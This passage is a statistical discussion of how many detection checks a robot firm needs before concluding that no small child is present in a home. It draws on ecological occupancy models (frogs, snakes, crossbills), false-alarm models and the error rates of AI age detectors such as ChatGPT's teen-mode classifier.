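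Few cars had such systems until recently. GlobalAutoRegs' *CPD Systems in Euro NCAP Vehicles*, which summarizes Euro NCAP's figures, reports that 31% of the 113 cars rated in 2025 had direct sensing, up from 12% in 2024. All of those systems covered the rear seats, but only 40% covered the front passenger seat.

A pass shows that the system can detect a child in the scenarios tested, but not how often it would miss one. Some scenarios are deliberately difficult, so a system that reliably detects a motionless newborn under a blanket will probably also detect a kicking three-year-old. But the bulletin sets no minimum detection rate or number of repetitions. A system that detects a child only 80% of the time would pass three single checks about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Taken alone, three successes in three trials are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. A manufacturer's dossier may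 contain much stronger evidence.

Estimating the detection probability in real use also requires knowing how often each situation occurs. If w is the share of real cases that fall into a situation and p is the detection probability in that situation, the overall detection probability is the sum of w × p over all situations. We can't estimate w from a fixed set of scenarios, which also leaves out situations such as a child in the luggage area. Drivers can also switch the system off for one journey or for up to 30 days at a time. A child left behind while it is off is a miss, regardless of how well the sensor performed in the laboratory.

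Tests suggest that performance varies between situations. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, used dummies that imitate newborns to test radar systems in the Genesis GV70, the Toyota Sienna and other vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of NHTSA's Research on Unattended Child Reminder Systems (UCRS)* (2026) reports that detection rates differed between vehicles and between seats, differences that a single p for "car radar" would hide.

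Older systems remind the driver to look in the back if someone opened a rear door at the start of the journey, but they don't sense the child. Prasad and Snyder (2024), in *Testing Rear-Door-Logic Based Unattended Child Reminder Systems*, tested 12 cars with this technology and got no alert in 24 of 74 tests with an unattended child. None of the cars could warn of a child who had climbed into an unlocked car. About a quarter of the 971 American children who died of heatstroke in vehicles between 1998 and 2023 had got in that way.

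The 24 failures are not an estimate of p, because Prasad and Snyder chose the scenarios instead of sampling them from real journeys. The owner's manuals did not specify an alert in any of those 24 tests, which shows that a detector can meet its specification and still miss many children. A firm that buys a child detector for its robot should therefore compare the situations in the maker's specification with those in its customers' homes.

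## How much searching is enough?

Once the firm has estimates of ψ and p, it can calculate how many clean checks it needs before switching on a robot. Ecologists use two rules for this kind of calculation. One limits the chance that every check misses someone who is present, and the other limits the probability that someone is present after every check has come back clean.

### Two rules for the number of checks

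The older *detection rule*, which gave 13 visits for the vultures, starts from how confident the searcher wants to be of finding a party who is present:

K = log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. If the firm wants a 99% chance of finding a child who is present and p is 0.50, K is 6.6, so it needs seven checks. The rule leaves out ψ and therefore gives the same number for a student flat as for a family house.

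Wintle and colleagues start instead from r, the highest remaining probability of presence that the searcher will accept. Solving Bayes' theorem for K gives the *Bayesian rule*:

K = [log(r/(1 − r)) − log(ψ/(1 − ψ))] / log(1 − p),

also rounded up. In the running example, the odds that a child is present start at 1 to 4. A limit of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the checks have to shrink the odds by a factor of about 25. Each clean check halves them, so four checks (a factor of 16) are too few and five (a factor of 32) are enough. A limit of 0.1% requires a factor of about 250, which takes eight checks.

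With p = 0.50, the two rules give these numbers of checks:

| Limit | Detection rule | Bayesian rule, ψ = 0.05 | Bayesian rule, ψ = 0.20 | Bayesian rule, ψ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

The limit in the second column applies to the chance of a miss, while the limit in the other columns applies to the remaining probability. A firm that uses the detection rule but wants to limit the remaining probability will search too much where children are rare and may search too little where they are common.

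The quality of each check usually matters more than the limit. With ψ at 0.20 and a limit of 1%, the firm needs 31 checks if p is 0.1, 15 if p is 0.2, 5 if p is 0.5 and 2 if p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% adds only 3 checks.

One objection to the Bayesian rule comes from *Threatened species impact assessments*, in which Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2015) point out that each time surveyors wrongly declare a site empty, the species may lose another site, and the losses add up across a region. They consider holding constant the probability of misclassifying an occupied site, as the detection rule does. The objection also applies to homes. With a limit of 1%, the Bayesian rule gives three checks where ψ is 0.05, which leaves a 12.5% chance of missing a child who is present, and eight checks where ψ is 0.60, which leaves a 0.4% chance. A toddler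 in a building where most residents are pensioners would get much weaker protection because toddlers are rare there.

The Bayesian rule limits the risk for each home with a clean search, while the detection rule gives each child the same chance of being found. A firm that wants both can calculate how many checks each rule requires and use the larger number. With a 1% limit on the probability that a child is present after a clean search, and a 95% chance of finding any child who is present, the firm would make five checks where ψ is 0.05 or 0.20, and eight where it is 0.60.

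### Frogs, snakes and a rare plant

The two rules can require very different amounts of searching, as in Wintle and colleagues' study of tree frogs in eastern Australia. At an occupied stream, the probability of finding the frogs was 0.56 for one night-time search and 0.35 for one night of automatic sound recording. The detection rule therefore requires four searches or seven recordings for a 95% chance of finding frogs that are present. But at the most suitable sites, on the largest streams with palms, a surveyor needs about nine clean searches or 18 clean recordings to be 95% sure that the frogs are absent. This is because the starting probability that frogs were there, inferred from those figures, was roughly 99%. Similarly, a cot and a stairgate make it so likely that a child lives in a home that a few clean checks should not persuade a firm otherwise.

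*Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* (Ward, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) applied the detection rule to grass snakes on the island of Jersey. Surveyors walked fixed routes and looked under sheets of roofing felt and metal laid out as shelter for snakes. With an average of 95 sheets per route, p was 0.33, and the paper gives seven visits for 95% confidence, with a 95% interval of 5 to 12. At exactly 0.33, surveyors would miss the snakes 6% of the time in seven visits, so rounding up gives eight. Jersey's volunteer scheme uses about ten sheets per site, which lowers p to 0.19 and raises the number of visits needed to 15, with an interval of 7 to 30. Surveyors who made only four visits, the scheme's usual minimum, would miss the snakes 43% of the time.

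Ward and colleagues describe these as the numbers of visits needed for confidence that snakes are absent, but their calculation leaves out ψ, the starting probability that snakes are present. They had chosen to survey some of the best snake habitat on the island, and estimated that snakes occupied 67% of the routes. If ψ is 67%, seven visits without finding a snake would still leave an 11% chance that snakes were there. Under the Bayesian rule, ten visits are needed with 95 sheets and 18 with ten sheets.

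A more thorough visit can replace many ordinary ones. The route with the most sheets (436) had an estimated p of 0.92, although the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99. If 0.92 is right, two visits satisfy even the Bayesian rule. The robot firm could similarly film in every room the family allows, instead of only from the charging dock.

Searches can take a lot of effort even when the target can't move. In *Incorporating detectability of threatened species into environmental impact assessment*, Garrard, Bekessy and colleagues (2015) found a critically endangered grassland plant in only half of their surveys at sites where it was known to grow. They applied both rules, which required far more effort than surveyors normally spend on this plant before a development.

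A searcher also can't safely take p from the literature, because published values vary widely. *Imperfect detection biases occupancy estimates in plants* reports a mean p of 0.46 across 1,427 kinds of plants and lichens, while an earlier study of grasses, other herbs and trees reported means of 0.77 to 0.88. To have a 95% chance of detecting a plant that is present, a searcher would need five surveys if p is 0.46 but only two if p is 0.88.

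### Searching by the hour

A reviewer watching camera footage can stop at any minute, so whole checks are an awkward unit of search effort. *When have we looked hard enough?* (Garrard, Bekessy and colleagues, 2008) proposes using failure-time analysis to set the effort for plant surveys. These statistical methods model the time until an event, which in a survey is the first detection.

Hauser, Garrard and Moore, in *Estimating detection rates and probabilities*, set out the simplest version. If detections happen at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, a search lasting t hours misses a party who is present with probability

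exp(−λt).

The average time to the first detection is 1/λ. This is the continuous version of (1 − p)^K, because each extra hour multiplies the chance of a miss by the same factor. If one hour of footage finds a child half the time, λ is 0.693 per hour and a reviewer needs 87 minutes on average to see a child who is there. The Bayesian rule becomes

t = ln[ψ(1 − r) / ((1 − ψ)r)] / λ,

which gives 4.6 hours of clean footage for a 1% limit and 8.0 hours for 0.1%.

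The firm can estimate λ by timing searches in homes where it knows there is a small child. Suppose reviewers watch up to two hours of footage from each of 20 such homes. They see a child in 15 homes after a total of 11.6 hours, and watch the full two hours from each of the other five without seeing one. The estimate is the number of first detections divided by the total search time, 15/21.6, or 0.69 per hour. If the firm left out the five failed searches, it would get 15/11.6, or 1.29 per hour, and would think that reviewers find 73% of children within an hour of footage.

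An hour of searching also has to be equally effective for every searcher. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment in which 12 people looked for 34 groups of potted hawkweed, an invasive plant, on two hectares of Australian high country. Searchers passed every group at least twice, and typically four times, but typically detected it only once. Only two of the 12 covered more than half the area in about an hour and a half. Similarly, hours of footage overstate the search effort if the robot spent most of them facing a wall.

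The formula also assumes that λ stays constant, but searchers tend to find the easy cases first. *Sampling Plant Diversity and Rarity at Landscape Scales* reports surveys in which rare species made up 5.8% of the plants recorded in the first 20 minutes and 9.0% of those recorded later. A firm that estimates λ from ten-minute clips will mostly measure how quickly reviewers notice easy cases, such as a child playing in the middle of the living room.

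### A few long checks or many short ones

If a child is away all day, the firm won't find the child in any of that day's footage. If a small child is away one day in five, and the firm has a 62.5% chance of finding the child in an hour of footage from a day when the child is home, then an hour from a random day gives it a 50% chance, as in the running example. If the firm watches five hours from one day, it misses the child 20.6% of the time, almost always because the child was away. If it watches one hour from each of five days, and the child's absences are independent from day to day, it misses the child 3.1% of the time. Across 200 homes with one small child each, the firm would miss about 41 children with the first plan and six with the second.

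Each extra visit leaves less time for searching, though. *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies* (Moore, McCarthy and colleagues, 2014) models a searcher who has B hours in total. Each visit takes up a fixed c hours for things like travel, so n visits leave B/n − c hours of searching per visit. The detection rate λ varies unpredictably from visit to visit. If it were constant, one long visit would be best, because the searcher would lose those c hours only once. The more it varies, the more the searcher gains from spreading the time over several visits.

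They applied the model to the same kind of tree frog, with ten hours available in total and each visit taking one hour on top of the time spent searching. At a site with a single frog, the average rate was 0.67 detections per hour, with a standard deviation 2.5 times the average. The best plan was three visits with 2 hours 20 minutes of searching each, which would find the frog 83% of the time. If the rate were constant at 0.67, the same seven hours of searching would find it 99% of the time. For a site with three frogs, the best plan was four visits, with a 97% chance of success.

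The exact number of visits mattered little. A simpler formula recommended five visits in both cases, which lowered the chance of detection by only 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points. Moore and colleagues also tested the model by having people search for plants in a Melbourne park. They used one year's searches to predict how many plots a searcher should visit the next year. The predictions were close to the best numbers, even for a species whose average detection rate they had overestimated by about 70%.

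Ignoring the variation can make a budget far too small. In one of their examples, the standard deviation of λ is 1.5 times its average, and each visit has a fixed overhead of half the average time to detection. A searcher who assumes a constant rate would set aside about three times the average time to detection to get a 90% chance of finding the species. With the variation, that budget is less than 50% likely to provide that 90% chance. The searcher needs 8.5 times the average time to be 90% sure of providing it, and 12.5 times to be 98% sure. With an average of 87 minutes, as in the running example, the three budgets are about 4, 12 and 18 hours.

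How the firm should divide its time therefore depends on how much effort it takes to set up each check, regardless of the check's length. Taking a short clip from a camera that is already installed requires almost no setup, so the firm can take clips from many different days. An employee who has to make an appointment and travel to the home should make fewer, longer visits.

### Different hours, sensors and questions

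If the firm can predict when a child will be easier to find, it should check at those times instead of spreading checks evenly. *Assessing Detection Probability and Survey Frequency for the Threatened Magnificent Broodfrog* reports that six surveys in poor conditions had less than a 40% chance of finding the frog, while three in average conditions had a 96% chance and one in excellent conditions had a 98% chance. With the earlier detection probabilities of 20% during nursery hours and 50% at other times, the firm needs 15 clean checks during nursery hours or five at other times to bring the chance that a child is present below 1%.

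Combining methods can help even more. Petitot and colleagues visited 49 ponds in southern France, and on every visit they listened for calls at night, searched the banks with a torch and dipped nets by day. Nets were essential for the midwife toad, which calls quietly and was hardly ever found by torch. For the common toad, one or two visits were enough with all three methods, but between April and June a surveyor without nets needed more than four. No single date suited every species. Petitot and colleagues recommend at least three visits between mid-March and the end of May, using all three methods, which gives a detection probability above 95% for every species with enough data to analyse.

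When checks differ in quality, the firm multiplies their chances of a miss instead of using (1 − p)^K. Suppose a questionnaire misses 20% of small children, a review of footage misses 40% and a phone call to another adult in the household misses 50%. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss a child with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%. With ψ at 0.20, the probability that a small child is present after all three find none is just under 1%. Getting below 1% with checks that each have a p of 0.5 would take five.

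A cheap check is worth making first, but repeating it may add nothing if the owner is concealing a child. Each new check should be able to succeed where the earlier ones failed, as in this plan for a home in the running example:

| Check (p = 0.5 for each) | A child whom it might find after earlier misses | Remaining probability if clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner who lives there or visits every week | – | 11.1% |
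| Review an hour of footage from a weekday evening | A child whom the owner left out | 5.9% |
| Review an hour of footage from a Sunday afternoon | A grandchild who visits at weekends | 3.0% |
| Listen for a child's voice early in the morning | A child in a bedroom without a camera | 1.5% |
| Ask a second adult in the household | A lodger's child whom the owner forgot | 0.8% |

The percentages depend on each check finding half of the children the earlier checks missed. The firm has to test this in homes where it knows there is a child.

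### Sharing a budget between homes

The firm can stop checking a home as soon as it finds a child there. Ward and colleagues calculate that stopping at the first snake would have reduced their 132 visits to 90 and nearly halved the number of sheets they checked. But most of the firm's checks are in the 800 of its 1,000 homes that have no small child, where it never finds a reason to stop early. In the first round, the firm finds 100 children, or one for every ten checks. It finds about six in the fifth round, or one for every 130 checks, and fewer than one in the eighth, which takes about 800 checks.

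If the firm can't check every home, it has to decide where to search. *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection* (Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy, 2014) solves this problem for invasive species, which cost more to remove if they aren't found early. It ranks sites by multiplying the probability that the species is present, its detection rate and the saving from early discovery. When money is short, only the highest-ranked sites are searched. The firm could replace the saving with the harm the robot might do to an undetected child.

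Suppose that 500 of the firm's homes are houses, where ψ is 0.35, and 500 are flats, where ψ is 0.05. The potential harm and p are the same in both. Two checks in every home, stopping when a check finds a child, would take about 1,900 checks and miss 50 children. If the firm always checks the home where a child is currently most likely to be, it gives each house up to four checks before it checks any flat. That takes about 1,630 checks, so the firm can use the rest to check 272 of the flats once each, and it misses 29 children in total.

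The other 228 flats get no checks, so each still has a 5% chance that a child is present. If the firm's limit is 1% per flat, it can't switch on the robot in any of them, however efficient the overall plan is. A plan that minimizes the total number of missed children doesn't necessarily make every home meet the limit.

The plan also depends on ψ being roughly right. In one example from Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy, setting the probabilities of presence at 60% of their true values raised the combined cost of searching and later removal by 14%, and setting them at 30% raised it by 69%.

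### More homes or more checks in the pilot

A pilot needs a different balance, because it measures ψ and p instead of clearing individual homes. MacKenzie and Royle calculated the number of visits per site that gives the most precise estimate of ψ for a fixed total number of visits:

| p per visit | ψ = 0.2 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
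| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The best number of visits per site is lower for rare species because repeat visits to empty sites provide no information about p, so it is better to visit more sites to find occupied ones. The firm's pilot already used the best number for its ψ and p, which is three checks per home. If the first check costs five or ten times as much as a later one, for instance because the firm has to persuade the family to take part, the best number rises to four.

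Visiting as many sites as possible can be wasteful when p is low. With ψ at about 0.4 and p at about 0.3, MacKenzie and Royle found that visiting 200 sites twice gives a standard error of 0.11. Visiting 80 sites five times takes the same 400 visits and reduces the standard error to 0.07. With only two visits per site, a surveyor would need 500 sites to match that.

These numbers minimize the error in ψ, but the firm also needs a good estimate of p. If ψ were 0.26, the top of the pilot's 95% interval, five clean checks would leave a 1.1% chance that a child is present instead of 0.8%. If the estimate of ψ were right but p were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the chance would be 1.9%. Guillera-Arroita, Ridout and Morgan (2010), in *Design of occupancy studies with imperfect detection*, show that when p matters too, it is more efficient to visit fewer sites more times each. They also recommend simulating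 small studies first, because the standard formulas for precision assume large samples. The firm could simulate 150 homes with four checks each and 120 homes with five, and choose the design that estimates the remaining probability more accurately.

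## What if the search reports someone who is not there?

The calculations so far assume that one detection proves a child is present. But checks sometimes report a child who isn't there, for instance when a camera mistakes a large doll for a toddler or a microphone picks up a cartoon. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (2025) points out that ecologists often overlooked such errors until they began to rely on software to identify animals.

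Suppose that each check of a home without a small child has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and call this probability f. An alarm is then ten times as likely in a home with a child (p = 0.50) as in one without (f = 0.05), so each alarm multiplies the odds that a child is there by 10. Each clean check multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If the firm checks each of its 1,000 homes five times, it should expect these results:

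| Alarms in five checks | Homes with a child | Homes without a child | Chance that a child is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 619 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 31 | 163 | 16% |
| 2 | 63 | 17 | 78% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 1 | 99% |

The possibility of false alarms only slightly raises the chance that a child is there after a clean search, from 0.8% to 1.0%. A single alarm in five checks leaves a 16% chance, slightly below the initial 20%, because if a child were there, five checks should detect the child two or three times on average. If the alarm comes on the first check, the probability jumps to 71%, and the four clean checks then bring it down to 57%, 41%, 27% and 16%. The firm can therefore no longer stop at the first alarm and assume that it has found a child.

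Treating any alarm as proof would deny the robot to 181 households without a small child, almost as many as the 194 it would deny correctly. Extra checks make this worse. If each check has a false-alarm rate f of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in K checks is 1 − (1 − f)^K, which is 23% for five checks and 40% for ten.

The 16% also assumes that false alarms are equally likely in every home without a child, which may not hold. *Integrating multiple sign types to improve occupancy estimation for inconspicuous species* reports that in surveys of pikas, small relatives of the rabbit, the false-detection rate for calls averaged 4.3%, and the most likely cause was a real pika calling from outside the survey site. A neighbour's child heard through the wall would likewise cause repeated false alarms in the same home. Suppose that one in ten of the homes without a child has such a neighbour,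 that half the checks there raise a false alarm, and that the other homes have none. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but 31 of the about 44 homes with one alarm in five checks have a child, so the chance that a child is present after one alarm is 71% rather than 16%.

### Two explanations for the same alarms

Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, added false alarms to the basic occupancy model. The probability of a particular history with y alarms in K checks becomes

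ψp^y(1 − p)^(K−y) + (1 − ψ)f^y(1 − f)^(K−y).

The first term covers homes with a child and the second covers homes without one. If f is zero, the second term is zero for every history with an alarm, which leaves the basic model. An alarm in a home with a child counts towards p even if a cartoon set it off, because the check still classified the home correctly.

Leaving out f can badly distort the estimates. Royle and Link simulated surveys with five visits per site and a true occupancy of 60%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the basic model gave average estimates of 69–72%, and with a rate of 10% it gave 76–82%. It did no better with 500 sites than with 100. In the firm's pilot of 200 homes with three checks each, a 5% false-alarm rate would lead the basic model to estimate ψ at about 0.40 instead of 0.20, and p at about 0.35 instead of 0.50. After five clean checks, the firm would estimate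 a 6.9% chance that a child is there, when the true chance is 1.0%, and would search far more than it needed to.

A different weakness of the larger model is that two opposite descriptions of the world can fit the data equally well. In Royle and Link's example, 80% of sites are occupied, 70% of visits to occupied sites detect the species, and 40% of visits to empty sites produce a false detection. The likelihood is the same if 20% of sites are occupied, the detection rate is 40% and the false-detection rate is 70%. The data show that there are two groups of sites and how often each produces detections, but not which group is occupied.

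Royle and Link solve this by assuming that p is greater than f, so the group with more detections is the occupied one. The assumption is sensible for any useful check, but the estimates become unstable when p and f are close together. They tried the model on birds at 50 stops along a survey route, each visited 11 times in about a month. For the common yellowthroat, it halved estimated occupancy from 72% to 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, an empty stop has a 69% chance of at least one false record in 11 visits. For the song sparrow, a false-alarm rate of only 1.9% lowered the estimate from 52% to 41%.

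The ovenbird's estimated occupancy fell from 84% to about 43%, which implies that observers reported ovenbirds where there were none. But Royle and Link found it hard to imagine a well-trained observer getting such a distinctive call wrong. Ovenbirds might instead live at almost every stop and be easy to hear at some and hard to hear at others. Both explanations give the same likelihood, so no analysis of these data can choose between them, even if it assumes p > f. The difference matters to the robot firm. If 80% of homes raise an alarm on 5% of checks, those homes may have no children and occasional false alarms, or they may have children whom the checks almost always miss.

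### Mixing certain with uncertain detections

Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, resolve the ambiguity with detections that cannot be false. In one version of their method, surveyors record each detection as certain or uncertain. For example, tracks might be uncertain evidence of an animal and a direct sighting certain. If b is the probability that a detection at an occupied site is certain, each check has these probabilities:

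| | No detection | Uncertain detection | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child present | 1 − p | (1 − b)p | bp |
| No child | 1 − f | f | 0 |

Certain detections happen only in occupied homes, so they break the tie by identifying which group has the children. The other checks of homes with a certain detection show how often a check finds a child who is there. Certain detections also help with the ovenbird problem. If the homes with few alarms had children who were hard to find, some of those alarms would be certain too, provided that b is about the same for those children.

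Suppose an employee reviews the recording behind every alarm and can confirm half of the alarms in homes with a child. One confirmed alarm establishes that a child is there. If there is one alarm in five and the employee cannot confirm it, the chance that a child is there is 8.8%. This is about half the earlier 16%, because the employee would have had an even chance of confirming the alarm if a child were there.

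In the other version, surveyors add a second method that never gives false detections. They need to use it at only some of the sites, but those must be representative of the rest, and the two methods together need at least three visits. A firm could use a cheap sound detector everywhere and arrange visits to a random sample of homes.

Miller and colleagues tested both versions in imitation surveys that used recorded calls of the southern leopard frog, so they knew which sites were "occupied". The basic model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. When they classified a small share of the true detections as certain, both new models were highly accurate. In simulations of 324 combinations of conditions, run 1,000 times each, the new models helped most when the species was rare and hard to detect and there were many visits. Using both kinds of detection also worked better than discarding the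 uncertain ones and fitting the basic model to the rest.

Miller and colleagues then combined the two versions in a survey of wild frogs at 124 sites in Maryland. They treated a few separate calls as uncertain and a louder chorus as certain, and surveyors also searched 34 wetlands for frogs they could see or handle. Allowing for false alarms cut the estimated occupancy for the pickerel frog by more than half, with an estimated false-alarm rate of 2.7%. For the bullfrog, the data slightly favoured the model without false alarms, even though the estimated rate under the other model was 3.0%. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the two models' estimates when it is unclear whether false alarms occur.

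The method depends on a good rule for what counts as certain. *Dynamic wildlife occupancy models using automated acoustic monitoring data* uses code 1 for a detection made by software and code 2 for a survey whose detections a person has verified. *Mislabeled and Misunderstood* (2026) counted an Indian herder's report of a large mammal as certain only if the herder could identify the animals in photographs without hints, including similar species such as the tiger and the leopard. A firm could similarly count a neighbour's report of a child as certain only if the neighbour can give the child's age and relationship to the household. If a mistaken report is counted as certain, the model will classify a home without a child as occupied, however many later checks find no child.

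The firm can also measure f in homes that it knows have no small child. Five alarms in 100 independent checks would give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 11%. If one of five checks then raised an alarm, the chance that a child is there would be 34% at the low end of that interval and 10% at the high end.

### Why the same alarm means less where minors are rare

Zhang and colleagues built an age detector for text conversations that found 90% of the minors in their test. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who were minors, was 94%. These figures and the numbers of minors and adults in the test imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.2% of the adults.

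That precision applies only to a group like the one in the test, where half the people were minors. If the detector finds 90% of minors and flags 6.2% of adults everywhere, its results mean quite different things in other groups:

| Minors among users | Flagged users who are minors | Unflagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 79% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 62% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.1% |

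If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, the detector would flag 90 minors and 56 adults. One in ten is a plausible share of minors for ChatGPT, which has an estimated 100 million weekly users under 18 out of more than a billion.

The 62% may be too low for a real service, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose adults who were easy to mistake for minors, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams. Adults who ask about mortgages should trigger fewer false alarms. But the conversations were synthetic, so the figure for a real service could be higher or lower.

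A small gain in finding minors can come with many more adults being misclassified. When Zhang and colleagues removed the similar past cases and other context that their system uses to check its conclusions, it found 92% of the minors instead of 90%, but its precision fell from 94% to 87%. The implied false-alarm rate rose to about 14%. In a population with one minor in ten, that version would find about two more minors per 1,000 users and wrongly flag about 72 more adults, although both changes look modest on a balanced test.

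### Adults in ChatGPT's teen mode

OpenAI's policy of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt makes false presences more likely. Before age prediction launched, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company might also ask for ID in some cases or countries. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, which covers the worldwide launch in early 2026, reports that the system placed adults, including paying subscribers, in teen mode. TechRadar suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about topics common among teenagers may make this error more likely. One user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if asked for one. These complaints show that the error happens, but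 not how often. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 6% of 900 million adult users, 54 million adults would be in the wrong version.

An adult mistaken for a teenager gets a version of ChatGPT that blocks or limits some features and some content, such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that this version became stricter on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's help page, a new age prediction can move even a long-time user of the adult version to the teen version. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

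To return to the adult version, the user verifies their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. Someone who refuses can keep using the teen version. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that users who had been wrongly classified would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. The later help page says that availability varies by account, although adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

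An adult can prove their age with a passport, but a household that a robot firm has wrongly flagged may find it harder to correct the mistake, because no document proves that a grandchild never visits. The household would have to accept more checks, perhaps with cameras in more rooms, and each check could raise another false alarm. For uncertain cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend human review and a way to appeal. They also advise against using their detector's output alone to trigger high-stakes automated actions.

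### Requiring two signals to agree

The firm could wait for two alarms before concluding that a child is present. With five checks in each of its 1,000 homes, different rules give these results:

| Alarms needed to refuse the robot | Homes where the firm misses a child | Homes without a child that it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 181 |
| 2 | 37 | 18 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 |

Requiring a second alarm prevents 163 wrong refusals but leaves an unsupervised robot in 31 more homes with a small child. Both a child and whatever causes false alarms are less likely to trigger the detector twice than once. Which rule is better depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

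Checking each home more than once can reduce both errors. With one check per home, the firm would miss 100 children and wrongly refuse 40 households. If it ran five checks and refused only when at least two raised an alarm, it would miss 37 children and wrongly refuse 18 households. This requires five times as many checks, and the figures assume that errors in the checks are independent.

The effect reverses if the firm requires agreement before it *clears* someone. Stewart and colleagues tested a rule that treats a speaker as an adult only if two answers both indicate one. A child gets through only if both answers are wrong, but one wrong answer is enough to turn away an adult. If each question independently turned away 10% of adults, the combined rule would turn away 19%.

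Agreement also helps less when both signals make mistakes about the same people. On 6-second recordings of pupils, Nemotron wrongly answered "yes" to the over-13 question 29.8% of the time and gave an age of 13 or more 23.1% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, both would occur in 6.9% of cases, but both occurred in 13.8%. With three attempts each, 23.6% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. When Gemini received only transcripts of the same recordings, it still classified the speaker as over 13 under the combined rule 41% of the time. Both answers came from the same model reading the same short transcript, so the second added little independent evidence.

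## How long does a finding of absence stay valid?

A clean search describes a home on the days when the firm searched it, but the robot will work there for the next four weeks. The calculations so far have assumed closure, meaning that the group of people present doesn't change, but a daughter may move back in with her baby, or a grandchild may come to stay for the school holidays. Online, a parent can break closure in seconds by handing a child a phone that is logged in to an assistant. Removing children from a service doesn't keep them out either. eSafety (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, found that many under-16s still had social media accounts, or could create new ones, after the country restricted accounts for that age group.

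Wildlife regulators often set an expiry date for surveys. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026), a survey that finds no bats is valid for at least five years, unless new information, such as a nearby survey or a major change to the habitat, suggests otherwise. The agency's Virginia office, in *Guidelines for how long an animal survey in Virginia is valid* (2022), allows only two years for fish and mussels. The professional body CIEEM, in *On the Lifespan of Ecological Reports & Surveys* (2022), considers it difficult to name a specific period because circumstances vary so much. Some findings, such as OpenAI's verification of a user's age, never expire.

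An expiry date doesn't show how likely it is that someone has arrived by then. To work that out, the firm needs to know how often children arrive.

### Arrivals and departures

The static occupancy model has a single ψ for the whole survey. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, extended it to sites that gain or lose a species between one period and the next. Their *dynamic occupancy model* adds two probabilities. The arrival probability, γ (gamma), is the chance that a site without the species has it in the next period. The departure probability, ε (epsilon), is the chance that a site with the species has lost it by then. Occupancy in the next period is

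ψ(t+1) = ψ(t)(1 − ε) + (1 − ψ(t))γ.

The first term covers homes that had a child and still do, and the second covers homes that have gained one. The same equation updates the probability of presence that remains after a clean search.

In the running example, five clean checks leave a 0.8% chance that a child is present. If a child arrives in 1% of empty homes each week and none leave, the chance rises to 0.008 + 0.992 × 0.01, or about 1.8%, after one week and 4.7% after four. Of the 806 or so homes with a clean search, about six had a child whom the checks missed. Four weeks later, about 38 have a child, and 32 of those children arrived after the search. Even a perfect search would therefore leave a 3.9% chance after four weeks.

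Departures make little difference over four weeks but matter over a year. If 4% of the homes with a child lose that child each week, the chance that a child is present after four weeks is 4.3%, compared with 4.7% if none leave. Without new checks, the chance keeps rising towards γ/(γ + ε), which is 20% here, the rate among homes that nobody has searched. After a year it is 18.7%, so the old search barely lowers the estimate.

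MacKenzie and colleagues tried their model on spotted owls in California and tiger salamanders in Minnesota. In simulations, it gave good estimates in most cases. Royle and Kéry (2007), in *A Bayesian state-space formulation of dynamic occupancy models*, applied the model to the crossbill, a finch that eats conifer seeds and appears in new places when cones are plentiful. Surveyors visited 267 one-kilometre squares in Switzerland three times each breeding season from 2001 to 2004.

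In 2001, crossbills occupied an estimated 24% of the squares, and one visit to an occupied square found them 58% of the time. Three visits that found none would therefore leave a 2.2% chance that crossbills were there. But crossbills moved into 26% of the empty squares by the next season, so the chance that they were there would by then have risen to 27%. In 2003, three such visits would leave a higher chance at first, 6.3%, but crossbills then moved into only 7% of the empty squares, so the chance a year later would be 11%, lower than the 27% a year after the 2001 visits.

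School holidays could affect homes in the same way. If a small child comes to stay in 10% of empty homes in the first week of the holidays, the firm's 0.8% rises to 10.7% by the end of that week. The model can include holidays as a covariate for γ, and the firm should check again when the holidays start, even if it checked recently.

### Telling an arrival from an earlier miss

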